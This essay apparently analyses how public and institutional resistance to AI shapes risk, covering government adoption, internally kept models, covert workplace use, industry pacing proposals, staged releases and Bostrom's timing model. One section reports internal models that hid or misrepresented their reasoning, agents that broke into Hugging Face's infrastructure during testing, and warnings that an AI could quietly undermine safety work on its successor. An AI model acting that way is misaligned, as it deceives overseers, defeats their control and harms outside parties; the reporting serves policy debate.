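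Resistance can also change which company supplies a technology. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused it unrestricted use, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, so the new supplier was not necessarily careless. But a customer that can replace a supplier that quickly has little reason to accept its conditions, unless the law imposes the same conditions on every supplier.

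### Governments and defenders left behind

Some of the slowest adopters of AI are the people responsible for controlling it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025), of the research group Forethought, argues that the US government is falling behind private companies in adopting AI and may become unable to deal with the dangers AI creates. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. The Defense Department held 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, leaving very little for civilian agencies, including most regulators. Vaintrob blames a shortage of technical staff, slow purchasing rules, old computers and little reward for officials who try something new.

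An agency that cannot use advanced AI will struggle to check what AI companies tell it. Later, after an attack or a scandal, officials might also rush to install powerful systems across the government with little testing, by which time few suppliers may remain and the government may have lost much of its bargaining power. Vaintrob thinks steady adoption now would be much safer, because agencies could build expertise and correct mistakes while the systems are still fairly weak.

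She also sees dangers in moving too fast. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could steer its decisions or access sensitive data, and automated military systems might escalate a conflict. She therefore favours measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical experts and letting agencies reuse each other's security checks.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal AI use had since accelerated but remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, made adoption harder by linking AI to job cuts. Like the football cutters of Sialkot, civil servants who expect a tool to eliminate their jobs have a reason to call it useless.

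People who defend computer networks have a better reason for holding back. In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's program can check immediately whether a break-in has worked, and the attacker loses almost nothing if it hasn't. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad repair could cut off a whole company. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports Chismon's advice to begin with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports of new threats, and to judge other uses partly by how easily someone could undo a mistake.

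This disadvantage may not last. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that people had similar fears about automated hacking tools in the 2000s, until defenders adopted the same tools. AI also helps fix software flaws. The group that maintains the core of Linux fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026). But a published fix can show attackers where to look, so institutions that are slow to install it are especially exposed.

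### The strongest models kept inside companies

A company that expects lawsuits, inspections and public anger when it releases a model may decide to keep the model for its own staff. Employees of the two leading laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, are already debating whether to do this, mainly because of safety concerns. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it.

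Some employees want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training them. Researchers also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

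Anthropic already relies on at least one model that outsiders cannot use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and producing data. The company described the model as one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release.

If a model stays inside the company that built it, criminals cannot rent it and customers cannot come to depend on it. But fewer people test it, and regulators may not know what it can do. It can also still do harm outside the company. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during internal testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

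In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, warned that an AI system helping to build its successor might undermine safety work without anyone noticing. They also warned that a company might gain enormous power from AI abilities that no outsider knew about. They proposed that companies set rules for which people and programs may use a model internally, share some information with governments, and plan with them for emergencies.

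A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the companies make the assessments themselves, so officials who lack technical staff may learn little from them. Public resistance can also give a company more reason to keep a model secret, which makes the model harder for the public to resist.

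### Use that nobody oversees

Bans can also hide the use of AI without ending it. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians quickly increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. But the ban also led OpenAI to add age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data, and within about a month the authority let the service return.

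In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, more than half of employees who used AI said they had hidden their use of it, and almost half had put company information into public AI tools. Bans can't explain all of this, because many of these people worked for employers with no policy on AI. But an employer who bans chatbots can't direct staff to one that keeps customers' records private, and employees who expect punishment will not report a chatbot's mistakes.

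The harm from covert AI use depends on the task. A pupil who secretly asks a chatbot for help with an essay harms mostly himself, but a nurse who secretly asks one about a dose may harm a patient, and if something goes wrong, the hospital will look for the cause in the wrong place. A ban still helps if most people obey it and the rest do little damage.

### Anger aimed at the wrong stage

Americans have voted against data centres, campaigned against AI in classrooms and gone on strike for contracts that protect jobs. Many of the most serious risks may arise before deployment, while companies train models and use them for research.

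| Restriction | Danger it can reduce | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| School ban on chatbots | Children's dependence on AI | Misuse by adults |
| Human signature on each decision | Some automated errors | Errors that the human also misses |
| Ban on a local data centre | Noise and strain on the power supply | All risks from models, if the company builds elsewhere |
| Tests before public release | Misuse by customers | Accidents during training and internal use |
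| Inspectors inside AI companies | Accidents and misconduct during development | Developers in countries without such rules |

Residents who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills are reasonably responding to the harm nearest to them, and nobody has asked them to vote on how companies train models. But politicians may treat a ban on data centres as their answer to the risks of AI. Vaintrob makes a similar point about rules inside government, where clumsy safeguards can raise the overall risk by crowding out better ones and making a problem look solved.

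Local anger could still be useful if officials connected it to the risks of development. For example, a state could grant permits only to companies that let independent experts examine their strongest models. Few companies would want to lose a site worth billions of dollars over this condition, though some would probably look for a state without it.

### Calls for restraint from people who build AI

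People inside the industry have aimed their proposals at development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted governments to have these tools before they needed them, a smaller request than an immediate halt.

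The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that in June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding regulation because transparency alone was no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

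A 90-day wait would matter more as research sped up. In the sequence Christiano imagined in 2021, research doubles in speed after six months, then after another three, with each interval half as long as the one before. Four such doublings would take about 11 months. If each doubling needed a new model, and the company stopped work for 90 days each time, the four would take about 23 months. The wait would make up a third of the time for the first doubling and four fifths for the last. A company that kept working with its older model during the wait would lose less time.

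David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an industry leader was trying to shape the rules in its own favor. Large companies can afford inspections more easily than small ones. But the rules Amodei described would apply to frontier laboratories, including his own, so they need not burden a small company that builds products on existing models. Whether Sacks was right would depend on the details of any law.

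Critics also ask why these companies keep building what they warn about. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a departing Anthropic researcher blamed commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". If he is right, a company can sincerely warn about AI while racing to build it. An American law could bind that company's domestic rivals but not Chinese laboratories, so Amodei's plan depends on the international tools requested in the July letter.

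Companies have shown some restraint without a law requiring it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. At about the same time, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. Outsiders could not independently tell which company had judged better, which is a good argument for putting evaluators inside both.

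### Releasing a model to some users first

A developer can also give careful users access to a model before careless ones. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure important software through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Other developers might therefore have needed about seven months to catch up, which would have given people more time to repair software.

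Anthropic itself ended part of that head start. In June, about two months after the restricted release, it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. The model was of the same class, but its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI later took a similar approach with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

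Selective release helps large software makers most, because AI developers are likely to trust these companies, which can act on what they learn. A small hospital with one overworked technician gets no early access and installs software fixes late. The AI developer also decides who counts as trustworthy, and it has a commercial interest in choosing its best customers.

On 12 June that year, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government had in practice created a licensing system, even though an executive order had promised a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

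The episode shows that a government can stop the use of a leading model almost overnight. But in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives asked for clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained that it was hard to build a business around a "moving target". Unclear rules can also harm safety, because a developer who doesn't know what test a model must pass can't prepare for it, and may decide that keeping the model inside the company is simpler. Clear tests have a weakness too, since AI companies might train their models to pass them, as the entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned Axios.

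### What a delay costs

Delay also harms people, because some die while waiting for better medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligent AI might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, but it might also kill everyone.

His simplest model considers only the life expectancy of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if:

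(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch extended life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer, since the options aren't limited to launching now or never. If people have an average of 40 years left, about 2.5% of them die each year. With a 20% risk of catastrophe today, waiting a year would then raise life expectancy only if it cut the risk to about 18% or less. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes a launch safe and very slow progress makes waiting not worthwhile.

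In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this calculation ignores future generations, who would never live if a catastrophe occurred. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying soon in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a risk. He offers no survey evidence for his guess about people's preferences, but Bostrom's model does not measure them either. Many parents would give up their own chance of a very long life to protect their children's ordinary lives.

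Bostrom chose to consider only existing people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the online version says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. The result also depends on the death rate without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine halved that rate, half as many people would die during a delay.

For many settings of his model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to a capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In the model, people face the danger when someone launches superintelligence, and they gain extra years of life only if they receive its medicines. Resistance that blocked the medicines but not the launch might therefore also do more harm than good, because the public would bear the risk without gaining those years.

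A delay also affects how prepared society is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Assuming no AI takeover, it estimates that the future would be 30% to 50% better with the 2035 date than with 2027, partly because governments and citizens would have had years to learn to use AI. It expects the 2045 future to be worse than the 2035 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence. A longer wait for superintelligence would also leave more time for an engineered pandemic or a great-power war to occur first. Forethought calls the note rough, and the percentages are largely guesses.

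The reasoning about preparation is more useful than the numbers. Slower research would give institutions more time to prepare. If research continued at full speed and only the spread of AI slowed, they would have no extra time and less experience with AI.

### Conflict before the technology arrives

Resistance might also turn into serious social conflict. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before such AI exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, which makes it fail. People who expect AI to take their jobs or freedom may organise against it, and their opponents will organise in response.

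He criticises accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that people would gradually become powerless without much resistance. The criticism is fair, since resistance has already begun in American local politics. But he doesn't estimate how likely a major conflict is. Such a conflict might stop a reckless project, or it might leave a government too divided to regulate AI or negotiate with its rivals.

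### When resistance protects and when it endangers

Resistance is most likely to protect people if it slows the step that creates the danger and society uses the delay to test the technology and prepare for it. It should leave defenders free to use AI. It becomes dangerous when careful developers and users obey it but reckless ones don't, or when it leads people to hide their use of AI. Refusing AI without a plan for what comes next is also risky, because people may rush to adopt it after a crisis.

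A water company could meet these conditions by not letting an AI system control its pumps until the system had passed a long trial, while using AI to search its own network for flaws. If the company banned AI altogether, its pumps would be safe from mistakes made by an AI operator. But criminals could still use AI to look for a way into the network, and an engineer might paste the plans of the plant into a chatbot at home.

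AI developers face a harder version of the same problem. A company that stops training for a year can use the time to make its models safer, but the public doesn't benefit if a less careful rival overtakes it in the meantime.
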